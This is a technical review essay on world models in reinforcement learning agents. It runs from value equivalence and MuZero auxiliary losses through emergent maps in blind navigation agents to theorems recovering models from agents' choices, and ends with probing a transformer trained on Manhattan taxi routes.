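Suppose a robot stands at a junction with one alcove on the left and another on the right. Turning left always leads to the left alcove, and turning right always leads to the right one. In the robot's crude model, both turns lead to the left alcove, so the model in effect merges the two. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, with no reward for the turn itself.

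| Errand | Value of left and right alcoves | True updates for turning left and right | Updates in the crude model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge, with a charger in each alcove | 10 and 10 | 9 and 9 | 9 and 9 |
| Fetch a parcel from the left alcove | 10 and 0 | 9 and 0 | 9 and 9 |

The crude model is as good as the true one for recharging, even though its prediction for a right turn has a transition error of 2, the largest possible on the scale used in the simulation lemma. For the parcel task, the crude model gives the robot no reason to turn left.

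Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models. The 100-square floor has four actions per square and 99 free transition probabilities per action, so a complete model has 39,600 free numbers. If the rewards are known and the policies together cover every action, ten independent value functions can leave up to 36,000 degrees of freedom. A hundred independent functions leave only the true model. An agent with few tasks can therefore have a model that is excellent for planning but wrong about most of the floor.

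A model that is equivalent for some value functions is also equivalent for any weighted sum of them. The agent can therefore keep its old transition model for a new task if it knows the task's rewards and the task's value functions are such sums. This doesn't apply to the parcel errand, because no multiple of (10, 10) gives (10, 0).

Grimm and colleagues also compared this principle with ordinary training to predict the next state. If a network is too small to represent the environment exactly, the weights that best predict next states may not make it value equivalent to the environment, even if other weights would. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explains that this is because ordinary training does not depend on how the agent will use the model, so the network may use capacity on irrelevant details.

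### Weak signals and new tasks

Value equivalence defines which models are good enough for a task, but training may not find one. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that MuZero performed poorly with only two hours of play per game. Rewards are single numbers and are rare in many games. Value targets are noisy because they depend on the agent's own estimates, and policy targets depend on a search through the model that is still being trained.

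They therefore added a consistency loss, which trained the model to make each predicted hidden state match the one that the network computed from the real next screen. This gave the model hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step. With this and two other changes, the agent's average score over 26 games was 1.943, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. Removing the consistency loss lowered the score to 0.881, a larger drop than removing either of the other changes caused.

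To see what the model encoded, Ye and colleagues trained decoders to redraw the screen from its hidden states. The decoders redrew the current screen well for both versions of the model, but they produced recognisable pictures of predicted screens only for the version trained with the consistency loss. This result may overstate how much information the other version lost. Its predicted hidden states had drifted away from the encoded ones, so some details may have survived in a form that the decoder could not read.

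Anand and colleagues found a similar gap in games with randomly generated levels. In *Chaser*, standard MuZero's hidden state for the current screen contained precise information about the character's position, but the state it predicted five steps ahead did not. After they added a reconstruction loss, the position remained readable over several predicted steps. The average score on new levels rose from 0.50 to 0.57 out of 1, and two losses that compared hidden states instead of pixels raised it to 0.63 and 0.64. They were somewhat surprised that standard MuZero lost the position, because a model for the task should need to know where the character is. Reward alone may be too weak a signal for a model to learn even the parts of the environment that affect reward.

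Other experiments with extra losses gave milder results. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that reconstruction made MuZero's model more accurate but did not fundamentally change how planning contributed to performance. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), agents trained with a decoder and a consistency loss played slightly better at two board games, but the effect in Atari varied by game.

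The other drawback appears when the task changes. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that an image network trained to predict rewards might be hard to reuse without retraining. Anand and colleagues tested transfer on a simulated robot arm. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those tasks but only 26.5% at new ones. With 45 training tasks, the figures were 77.2% and 17.7%.

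However, adding reconstruction left success on the new tasks at 25.0% and 18.5%, so a richer training signal did not solve the problem. Anand and colleagues suspect that the model represented features of the old tasks too heavily, but they give other possible reasons. The training data came mostly from behaviour suited to the old tasks. The agent also had to discover the new reward, which it could not have learned from even a perfect model of the arm's movements. After further practice on the new tasks, success in the ten-task version rose to 94.1%.

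### Which signals add a variable to the model?

A model might lack a variable because the data contain no information about it, or because training rewards encoding it too little. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, tested these possibilities in artificial environments where every relevant variable was known. In the main environment, four slowly changing numbers controlled part of an image, alongside a distracting pattern that varied much more. A probe measured how well the trained model encoded the four numbers. R² is the share of their variation that the probe recovers, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

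A linear probe could recover the four numbers from the image itself with an R² of about 0.85. But when the model reconstructed images and also predicted a single weighted sum of the four numbers, the probe's R² for all four was only 0.10. When the model had to predict each number separately, it was 0.765. Vakalis then varied the number of independent targets from one to four, and the model encoded as many variables as it had targets. Giving a single target more weight in the loss did not add a second variable. Shuffling the targets between examples removed the effect.

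This fits Grimm and colleagues' derivation, in which each independent value function adds a constraint on the model. It also explains more exactly why a reward can be a weak signal. In this setting, one target constrained only one combination of the variables, and strengthening that target could not constrain the others.

Reward and value targets add only details that the other training signals don't capture. In another environment, where all four variables were visible in every image, a model trained on reconstruction alone encoded all of them, and adding value prediction contributed none. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, could also retain a cue that appeared early in an episode and then disappeared, although the memory faded as the delay grew.

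A model can also fail to encode a variable that is present in the data. One of Vakalis's variables determined how strongly each observation depended on the previous one. No single image revealed it, but a simple calculation on successive images recovered it with an R² of 0.81. None of five models trained only to predict the next observation encoded it in a form the probes could read. Knowing the variable would have reduced their loss by only about a third of 1%. After Vakalis added the variable as a direct target, R² rose to 0.78 in one training run. A second run memorised the training episodes until Vakalis gave the target ten times as much weight.

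When a variable could be learned either directly from images or from how the system responded over time, Vakalis's model read it from the images, even in a setting where losing the responses would have raised the training error more. This was contrary to Vakalis's prediction that the model would rely on the source whose loss would raise the error more. When Vakalis removed the direct source, the model learned the variable from the responses, with an R² of 0.90. Chance also affected the outcome near the point where learning from responses became possible, where 9 of 20 training runs with the same settings encoded the variable above the threshold.

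The environments were small and artificial, and the main result assumes that each target is a weighted sum of the variables. Vakalis notes that a single reward can constrain several variables at once if it depends on them in a more complicated way than a weighted sum. Navigation is a good setting to look for this effect, because the shortest route to a goal can depend on many walls.

### Maps in agents that cannot see

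Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to navigate virtual copies of real houses, rewarding them only for getting closer to a goal and reaching it. The agents received no images and had no touch sensor. At each step, an agent's only inputs were the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to its starting point. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. Each agent used a standard recurrent network with no component designed to hold a map.

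The agents stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal in 95.1% of episodes in houses they had never encountered. The researchers also scored path efficiency, the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, with failures counting as zero. For comparison, they wrote a simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits. They even supplied the direction to turn at each wall.

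| Agent | Success | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Wall-following program, told which way to turn | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera, from earlier work | 94.0% | 83.0% |

The blind agents depended on memory. Without it they almost never succeeded, and their performance improved as memory grew to about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels about 89 metres on average. The memory also recorded collisions, although no sensor reported them. A linear probe detected whether the last action had ended in a collision with 98% accuracy, and 10 of the 3,072 numbers in memory were enough for 96%. The agent could infer a collision from its position, which changes in an unusual way when a wall blocks a forward step.

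To find out what else the memory held, Wijmans and colleagues trained a second agent of the same design. They called it a probe, but it navigated, whereas the probes described so far read an agent's activity. When the first agent reached its goal, they copied its memory into the second agent, which they placed at the first agent's starting point and gave the same goal. The second agent, also blind, had never been in the house. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. It cut out detours and took shortcuts through places the first agent had not visited.

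Only part of this gain came from the copied memory. In one control, the second agent started with an empty memory. In another, it received the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had led along the first agent's path. Path efficiency was 13 points higher with the first agent's memory than in either control, so this difference better measures what the first agent had learned about the house. The memory helped equally on the return journey from the goal to the start, which a stored list of moves would not easily explain.

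Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network, the decoder, to predict from the first agent's final memory which areas within 2.5 metres of its path were open floor. They scored each predicted map by dividing the area it shared with the real map by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, making a corridor. Some of the detail in the maps must have come from the decoder, which had learned what houses usually look like, so the maps are more complete than the agent's own memory.

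The memory was also selective. Another decoder predicted where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. It made larger errors for positions on excursions, stretches in which the agent walked roughly in a loop and came back. Such a loop usually contributes nothing to reaching the goal. The agent's memory kept less about these places than about the rest of the route, even though the agent sometimes spent many steps there.

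The range of environments, as well as the reward, affected what the agents learned. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised the shortest paths, and it succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one.

Wijmans and colleagues did not find conclusive evidence of such maps in agents with depth cameras. They conjecture that sighted agents can solve the task in easier ways, so training is less likely to produce a map. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) found spatial information in the memory of a sighted agent. They studied 262 episodes in which a physical robot with a camera and depth sensors drove through a real building. The robot's memory contained elements of the layout and of the area it had already explored, and somewhat precise plans over a limited distance ahead.

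The two results are compatible because the agents faced different problems. The robot moved fast, and its position estimates were imperfect. Its training also included an extra target, the current position of the goal relative to the robot, which could have encouraged it to keep track of space. It trained in a simulator that reproduced how the real robot speeds up and slows down, and it succeeded in 92.5% of real episodes. The same agent trained in a simulator where movement was instantaneous succeeded in 10%. Training does not reward a policy for learning a robot's response times if the simulator leaves them out.

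### Selecting details for the current task

Some methods keep reconstruction, which gives a rich training signal, but use the task to decide how much each part of the image counts. Hutson and colleagues calculated how much the agent's chosen action would change if each pixel changed slightly, and weighted that pixel's reconstruction error accordingly. Because these weights are noisy for single pixels, they averaged them over each object, using a separate network to find the objects. They also spread a tenth of the total weight evenly over the image, because the policy can't identify what matters early in training, and an agent that modelled only what its policy already used might never improve.

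They combined the weighting with a penalty that discouraged the image network from encoding the agent's previous action, which the world model received separately. Each score in the table is the cheetah's average over three training runs.

| World model | Plain background | Distracting background |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 158 |
| With object weighting only | 654 | 231 |
| With the action penalty only | 674 | 324 |
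| With both | 712 | 383 |

The penalty alone produced most of the improvement on the distracting background. That background depended partly on the agent's previous action, so the penalty suited this distraction especially well and might help less with others. Weighting by the task may make a model harder to reuse, although the agent adapted quickly when the researchers changed the task in an early test.

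*World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfigWM, a system that lets the user change what the model encodes without retraining it. ConfigWM receives an image and a description of the task, such as which coloured block to push. Its image network was trained on pairs of pictures, one cluttered and one showing only the relevant objects. Given the cluttered picture and the task description, it learned to produce the encoding of the clean picture. A second network then learned how each action changes this encoding, and the system planned by searching for actions that would bring the encoding close to that of the goal.

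The researchers tested ConfigWM on a two-room navigation task, a block-pushing task and a robot-arm task, adding up to eight moving distractors that resembled the target. With eight distractors, ConfigWM kept on average 83.8% of its success rate without distractors, while the competing methods kept 42.0%. The competing methods had trained on scenes with the same number of distractors, so exposure to distractors alone did not teach them which object to follow. But ConfigWM's image network also learned from distractor-free images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the task description.

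In a further test, Shen and colleagues isolated the effect of the task description by giving ConfigWM one for the wrong object and leaving everything else unchanged. Average success fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% of a policy that acts at random. Pictures decoded from the model's internal state showed the block named in the description and largely omitted the others. With this design, a model can represent the same place accurately for one task and almost not at all for another, however often it has seen that place.

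People seem to select details for each task in a similar way. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that a planner chooses which obstacles to include in a mental model by weighing how well the resulting plan works in the real environment against the number of obstacles it has to consider. They asked participants to move a dot through mazes and then tested their memory of the obstacles. Participants remembered obstacles that mattered for the choice of route better than irrelevant ones, even when the relevant ones were far from the path they took. The theory still helped to predict their memory after the researchers accounted for results from control groups who had only looked at the same patterns or had followed a marked path without planning. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies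 the idea to driving, where a driver who ignores a car in the passing lane may plan an overtaking manoeuvre that ends in a crash.

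## How much of its environment must a capable agent model accurately?

Each new task with an independent value function narrows the range of models that are good enough, so an agent that can pursue a very wide range of goals should need an accurate model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind. The theorem depends only on how well the agent performs, so it applies regardless of how the agent works internally.

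### Reading a model from an agent's choices

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the full state. Its policy chooses each action deterministically, based on the goal and the history so far.

A goal can be a single step, such as eventually reaching the charger, a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, an agent with failure rate δ must have a probability of success at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. With δ = 0.2, the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as the best policy, even at goals where the best policy usually fails.

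Suppose an observer wants to know the probability P that a step east succeeds on a certain slippery square. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. The agent can step north first, in which case 50 attempts to step east from that square must produce at most k successes, or it can step south first, in which case they must produce more than k. The first step has no effect except to commit the agent to one alternative. Since the agent can't influence how many attempts succeed, it does best by choosing the more likely alternative.

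As k increases, "at most k" becomes more likely than "more than k", and an optimal agent switches to it at the median number of successes. If P is 0.3, the chance of at most 14 successes is 45% and the chance of at most 15 is 57%, so the agent switches at k = 15. Dividing 15 by the 50 attempts gives 0.3. The observer can therefore recover P by trying each k in turn and watching only the agent's first step. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, one for returning to the square and stepping east and one for the outcome, so 50 attempts plus the opening step give a depth of 101.

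An agent with δ above zero may switch too early or too late, because near the median both alternatives are almost equally good. Richens and colleagues proved that the recovered probability P̂ still satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an optimal agent at depth 101 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.071. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy has the same error limit if it does so on every goal up to depth 1,001.

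Richens and colleagues' first theorem depends on the agent having multi-step goals. Their second theorem is about an agent that is optimal only at goals it must reach with its next action. An observer can't determine any transition probability from this agent's choices, because the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work.

### Unlikely outcomes

The error limit depends on P. The table gives the limit for an optimal agent, first as an absolute error and then as a percentage of P.

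| Probability of the outcome | Error limit at depth 101 | Error limit at depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.071 (14%) | 0.022 (4%) |
| 0.1 | 0.042 (42%) | 0.013 (13%) |
| 0.01 | 0.014 (141%) | 0.0044 (44%) |
| 0.001 | 0.0045 (447%) | 0.0014 (141%) |

The limit shrinks as the outcome becomes rarer, but more slowly than P does. At P = 0.01 and depth 101, the limit is larger than P, so the theorem does not rule out an agent that treats the outcome as impossible. The either-or goals show how this can happen. The chance that the outcome never occurs in 50 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so "at most zero" is the better choice. An optimal agent therefore makes the same choices it would make if the outcome were impossible. With goals of this type, a 1% chance and an impossible outcome first lead to different choices at 69 attempts, or depth 139.

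Richens and colleagues conclude that agents that are limited to short goals or perform imperfectly need only fairly sparse models that cover the more common transitions. Agents need more detailed models to succeed more often or pursue longer goals.

### Seldom visited places

This conclusion still requires an accurate model of a storeroom that the agent rarely enters. P describes what happens once the agent is in a state and acts, regardless of how often it gets there, and the visitation distribution d(s) does not appear in the bound.

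In the original two-room grid, before any floor was slippery, every transition has probability 0 or 1, so the error limit is zero for both rooms at any depth. If a step east can't fail, an agent that commits to the alternative in which the step fails has a failure rate of 1 at that goal. An agent with any δ below 1 over all these goals must therefore have an exact model of room B, even if it spent only 5% of its training there. If a corridor in room A had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fall, the agent could cross it every day and still wrongly treat the fall as impossible.

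The two cases can overlap. Suppose a trapdoor opens once in a thousand steps and leads to a cellar with a staircase back up. A competent agent may model the trapdoor inaccurately, but it must model the cellar accurately. The goals have no deadline, so the agent can keep crossing the trapdoor until it falls through, and a goal about the cellar counts as much as any other.

An agent can have an uneven model of predictable places only if its competence is uneven too. The theorem assumes that δ holds for every goal, including those in the storeroom, so the delivery robot that is nearly useless there does not meet the assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that real agents' models are evenly accurate.

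In experiments by Richens and colleagues, agents learned from random walks of various lengths in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. No agent met the assumption, because every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth tested. This made δ equal to 1, so the bound gave no information. The models recovered from the agents' choices were still accurate on average, and more so for agents that could handle deeper goals. But because the errors were averaged over transitions, we can't tell whether they were concentrated in a few states.

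### Certifying one transition at a time

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from agents that are better at some goals than others. It proves that if an agent is less than optimal at even one goal, no failure rate below 1 can hold for goals of every depth. The proof chains copies of that goal. If the agent succeeds 95% as often as the best policy on one copy, it succeeds 49% as often on 14 copies in a row. The result covers agents that choose actions without randomness from the current state and goal alone, and it assumes that they attempt each copy the same way. It also requires goals of unlimited depth, so an agent may still satisfy the condition of Richens and colleagues up to a fixed depth.

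Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose highest achievable success probability depends only on that transition. Their algorithm makes the agent choose between exactly r successes in N attempts and exactly r + 1, for each r from 0 to N − 1. From the formula for the two probabilities, r is the better choice exactly when

P ≤ (r + 1)/(N + 1).

Each choice by an optimal agent thus places P on one side of a known point, and together the points divide the range from 0 to 1 into N + 1 equal intervals. If an agent facing 50 attempts first prefers the lower number at r = 15, P lies between 15/51 and 16/51. The algorithm takes the midpoint, 0.304, as its estimate. Imperfect agents make the intervals wider, and for δ below 0.5 the error is at most

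1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

With 50 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0, this limit is 0.01, compared with 0.071 from the earlier bound at the same depth. The first term falls as 1/N, but the second doesn't fall, so greater depth can't compensate for a persistent failure rate. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the limit never drops below 0.031, and the earlier bound is tighter beyond about 250 attempts.

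In Lu and colleagues' experiments with n = 100 and δ = 0.01, their limit exceeded the measured error by 0.35 percentage points, and the earlier limit exceeded it by 5.31. But they used n = 100 in both formulas, although n is the number of attempts in their method and the depth in the earlier one. This makes the earlier limit about 1.4 times too large, which explains only a small part of the difference.

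The algorithm also needs the true value of P as an input. After recording the agent's choices, it certifies the transition only if P lies in the interval those choices imply. The method therefore can't discover how an unfamiliar environment works. In the experiments, certified transitions had much smaller errors than uncertified ones, which is unsurprising because keeping only intervals that contain the true value tends to produce that difference.

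Lu and colleagues argue that some outside reference is unavoidable. If an agent performs badly, any model in which its behaviour looks competent must differ from the real environment somewhere. For example, an agent that always turns the wrong way at a junction would look competent in a mirror image of the building. They say a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements could supply P, and they leave a version that relies on behaviour alone to future work.

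The method is thus best suited to auditing an agent in a simulator. Logged data help least in rarely visited places. With ten logged attempts and P = 0.5, the standard error of the reference value is 0.16, about 16 times the error limit of 0.01 for an optimal agent. The algorithm also inspects only the agent's first action, so a certificate does not show that the agent could return to the square for all 50 attempts.

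The share of transitions that passed depended strongly on δ and the number of attempts. Lu and colleagues built ten agents that planned with models estimated from 4,000 random steps in a 20-state environment. They then sampled transitions whose probabilities were between 5% and 95%. At δ = 0.01, 26.0% of the transitions passed with 25 attempts but only 3.2% passed with 400, because more attempts narrow the intervals and so expose smaller errors. At δ = 0.1, 46.0% passed with 25 attempts and 24.7% with 400. The sample excluded the rarest outcomes, for which the theorem of Richens and colleagues requires the least relative accuracy.

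In one demonstration, a key and a door were placed at certified transitions in a maze of 625 squares, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. With only two tasks, the demonstration doesn't measure how well certificates predict success.

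### Random choices and average performance

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues to agents that choose actions at random. The extension requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between the two alternatives always succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, yet its choices contain no information about P. The error limits are also looser than in the original theorem. With 50 attempts and P = 0.5, the limit is 0.11 for an agent with δ = 0 and 0.18 for one with δ = 0.4.

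Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The goal "exactly 25 successes in 50 attempts" permits about 126 trillion sequences, whereas Cifuentes used goals that permit only two, such as r successes in a row or s failures in a row. If P is the probability of success, an optimal agent prefers the successes when Pʳ is larger than (1 − P)ˢ, so its choices for different values of r and s narrow down P. The error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than in the original theorem.

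A more realistic assumption is that the agent performs well on average, with failures at some goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a version for this case that also allows random choices. Let δ̄ be the failure rate averaged over all transitions and all values of k. For one choice of the constants in the theorem, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

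1.73/√N + 1.5δ̄, plus a term of order 1/N.

This average can be low even when the agent models a whole room badly. The 100-square floor has 100 × 4 × 100, or 40,000, transition probabilities. Suppose an agent can always return to a given square, but expects every step in room B, which is half the floor, to land on the wrong neighbouring square. Each of the room's 200 combinations of square and action then has two wrong probabilities, one for the real next square and one for the expected one. That makes 400 errors, or 1% of the total. The agent makes the wrong commitment at nearly every k for those 400 transitions and the right one for the others, so its average failure rate is also about 1%. The rate is low because most of the 40,000 probabilities are zeros for impossible jumps, which the agent gets right.

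### What an agent must know when it can't see everything

Cifuentes also proved that the bound for random policies holds when the agent receives only partial observations. Surprisingly, this includes environments in which every state looks the same. In a completely dark version of the two-room grid, the agent would never know where it was, but an observer could still recover each square's transition probabilities from the agent's choices.

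This is possible because the goals refer to the real squares and have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually make all 50 attempts from the chosen square without knowing that it has done so. To make its opening commitment, it only needs to know how often a step succeeds on a square it can't recognise. As Cifuentes points out, the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead, since the best policy in a completely dark building would not depend on the transition probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent were penalised for taking too long.

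Nayebi instead used goals about future observations. Each is a bet on whether a given series of actions will lead to a given observation. If the agent can bet only for or against the event, an observer can tell from its choices only whether it considers the event more likely than not. An agent that puts the probability at 60% bets the same way as one that puts it at 90%. The observer can recover the probability by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varying that chance. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05.

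Bets also show what an agent has to remember. Suppose an agent has seen a light in one of two otherwise identical corridors, and the chance of a door ahead is 90% in the corridor with the light and 10% in the other. If its memory is the same in both corridors, it must bet the same way in both. Always betting on the door gives the best possible success rate in the corridor with the light, but only a ninth of the best rate in the other. An agent that does well on such bets must therefore remember whether it saw the light, though it may forget distinctions that none of the bets depend on.

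Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, studied agents in environments with a hidden condition, such as controls that are sometimes reversed. Two conditions may call for different actions at the same place. They proved that an agent's memory must differ between the conditions at that place if its total reward falls short of the optimum by less than

½ · ρ · γᵀ · g.

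Here ρ is a lower limit on the probability that a nearly optimal agent reaches the place, T is the latest step at which it does so, and g is the value lost by choosing a wrong action there. With γ = 0.99, g = 1 and a place that the agent always reaches, the threshold is 0.45 if T is 10 and 0.067 if T is 200. If the agent reaches the place in only 5% of runs, the threshold for T = 10 drops to 0.023, because a mistake in a place the agent seldom reaches reduces its average reward only slightly. An agent with a shortfall of 0.1 must therefore distinguish the conditions at a place it always reaches by step 10, but the theorem doesn't require this at the later or rarer place. In contrast, the goals of Richens and colleagues test every place separately and without a deadline.

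To test the theorem, Yamin and colleagues built a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. In half the episodes, the up and down controls were swapped, and the agent had to discover this by trying them. Over eight training runs, an agent without memory reached the correct end in 19% of episodes. Guessing would have given 50%, but this agent often ran out of time at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded in 75% to 88% of episodes, and one that was told whether the controls were swapped always succeeded.

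On the first visit to the fork, when the agents had no evidence yet about which condition applied, a probe could not decode the condition from any agent's activity. On later visits, the probe's accuracy was at least 97% for the agents with memory and 50% for the agent without it.

An agent's memory can distinguish two conditions without containing a model of how they work. To prove that local transition probabilities can be decoded from memory, Yamin and colleagues needed a further assumption, that the memory is good enough to estimate values for an additional set of goals that test one-step predictions. In the fork experiment, a decoder trained on one agent's memory mispredicted the next square at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common square. For the agent without memory, the decoder and the constant guess were both wrong 28% of the time. If two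 conditions have different transitions but call for the same actions, the first theorem does not require the agent to distinguish them.

### Behaviour and internal representation

If an observer can recover an accurate model of the environment from an agent's choices, those choices contain the information needed to predict the environment. This does not show that a probe could find the information in the network's activity, or that the agent uses it to plan. Each choice shows only which of two alternatives the agent prefers, and the observer combines the choices into a probability. An observer could recover the same model from a table listing the right first action for every goal, although the table contains no separate estimate of that probability. A neural network computes its policy from internal activity, so the information must be present in some form, but it may be scattered across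 the network's responses to many goals.

Some causal relationships cannot be determined even from exact transition probabilities. Suppose a machine's temperature and its warning light always change in the same time step. An agent can pursue new goals without knowing which change causes the other. Richens and colleagues note that it would need this knowledge to adapt to changes in the environment itself, such as a disconnected light.

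The recovered model can also differ from the agent's own model. The theorem assumes that the agent does well in the real environment, so its choices must reflect the real probabilities. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm recovers the agent's own model if one assumes instead that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. For the agent that turns the wrong way at a junction, the algorithm would then recover the mirrored building.

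An agent may have an accurate model even if an observer can't recover one from its behaviour. The agent may choose badly because it plans badly, and a probe might then find knowledge that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail certification, since either a planning error or an inaccurate model could be responsible.

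## Does a model trained on Manhattan taxi rides have a poor map, or trouble using a good one?

Researchers disagree about whether the mistakes of a network trained on taxi rides come from an inaccurate world model or from poor use of an accurate one. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformer networks to predict driving directions in Manhattan. They concluded that the models' implicit maps were incoherent. Beckmann and colleagues then looked inside one of these models and found an accurate map, which the model sometimes failed to use because it lost track of the taxi's position.

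### Three sets of rides

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 street segments, counting the two directions of a two-way street separately. Each ride is a list of the origin, the destination, a series of moves (each in one of eight compass directions), and an end marker. The models received no coordinates or street plan. To predict legal moves reliably, a model has to infer the taxi's current intersection from the origin and the moves so far.

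The researchers generated three sets of rides. They trained a small and a large model on each set and analysed whichever predicted new rides better.

| Training rides | How the researchers made them | Number of rides | Size of the model they analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | The shortest route between the pickup and drop-off points of a real taxi ride | 2.9 million | 89 million parameters |
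| Noisy shortest paths | The same, after randomly lengthening streets to imitate traffic | 31 million | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Random walks | A random starting point, then 3 to 100 moves along randomly chosen streets | 91 million | 1.5 billion parameters |

These sets differ greatly in coverage. A shortest route never includes a wrong turn, so the first model was trained only on moves that were efficient for trips people had taken. A random walk is equally likely to take any street out of an intersection, and its destination is wherever it stops.

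### Legal moves and impossible streets

On trips between new pairs of intersections, all three models produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. The shortest-path model found the shortest route in 97% of cases. When given partial rides, each model almost always assigned the highest probability to a legal next move.

A model can pass this last test without representing the state at all. Vafa and colleagues describe a game like Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

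The researchers therefore tested longer continuations. In the compression test, two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, so any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. They sampled continuations after one route. A model failed if, after the other route, it gave any move in those continuations a probability below 1%. The random-walk model passed for 50% of the states tested, the shortest-path model for 10% and the noisy model for 5%. The shortest-path model did worse at intersections with more two-way streets.

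A companion test measured whether the models could tell different states apart. The researchers collected continuations that were legal in one state but not in another and checked whether each model accepted them only where they were legal. The random-walk model did so for nearly all of them, compared with 20% for the shortest-path model and 24% for the noisy one.

Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each model's rides implied. They had each model generate rides between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and traced them on the real street map. When a ride contained an illegal move, an algorithm added a false street in that direction, choosing the nearby endpoint that let the ride continue for longest. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, the researchers altered random moves in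 correct rides to make errors as common as in the model's rides. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They took this as evidence that the model's errors were not just occasional slips in using a correct map.

The detour test sometimes replaced a model's chosen move with the legal move the model had given the lowest probability, always leaving a way to reach the destination in time. The table shows how many rides the models still completed.

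| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest-path rides averaged about 38 moves. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about 68% of rides that long would have no detour. The model completed 66%, which suggests that a single detour usually made it fail.

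Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast between two Othello models. The model trained on artificial games passed the compression test for 98% of board positions, while the model trained on championship games passed for almost none. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with the least likely legal ones, the artificial-games model still produced legal games 99% of the time, compared with 1% for the championship model. Models trained on more varied sequences did better in both Othello and taxi navigation, but the researchers judged that none of the taxi models came close to recovering the street map.

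### The map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann and colleagues studied the large random-walk model. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activity over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections, which gave each intersection a direction in the space of possible activity. They then estimated the taxi's position on a new ride by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activity.

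In layer 18 of 48, this simple reader identified the right intersection 99.7% of the time. It was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections, and 77.8% accurate at the worst one. The model therefore encoded position with fairly even accuracy across Manhattan.

They then tested whether the model used this information. In each trial, the taxi was at an intersection X, one move from its goal. The researchers subtracted the direction for X from the model's activity and added the direction for T, another intersection next to the goal that required a different move. In 200 trials, the model switched to the correct move for T 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections and 0% without an edit. In a larger set of trials, the edit worked more than half the time for 94.0% of the intersections tested.

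A map also has to show how the intersections are connected. The researchers trained one probe for each compass direction to predict where a move would lead, and the probes were right 89.2% of the time on intersections left out of training. In another test, the researchers inserted the vector representing an intersection into the network, gave it a move, and checked which intersection's signal grew most. The correct neighbour came first for 76.6% of streets and among the top five, out of 4,516 candidates, for 93.3%. The evidence that the network represents street connections accurately is good, but weaker than the evidence for intersections.

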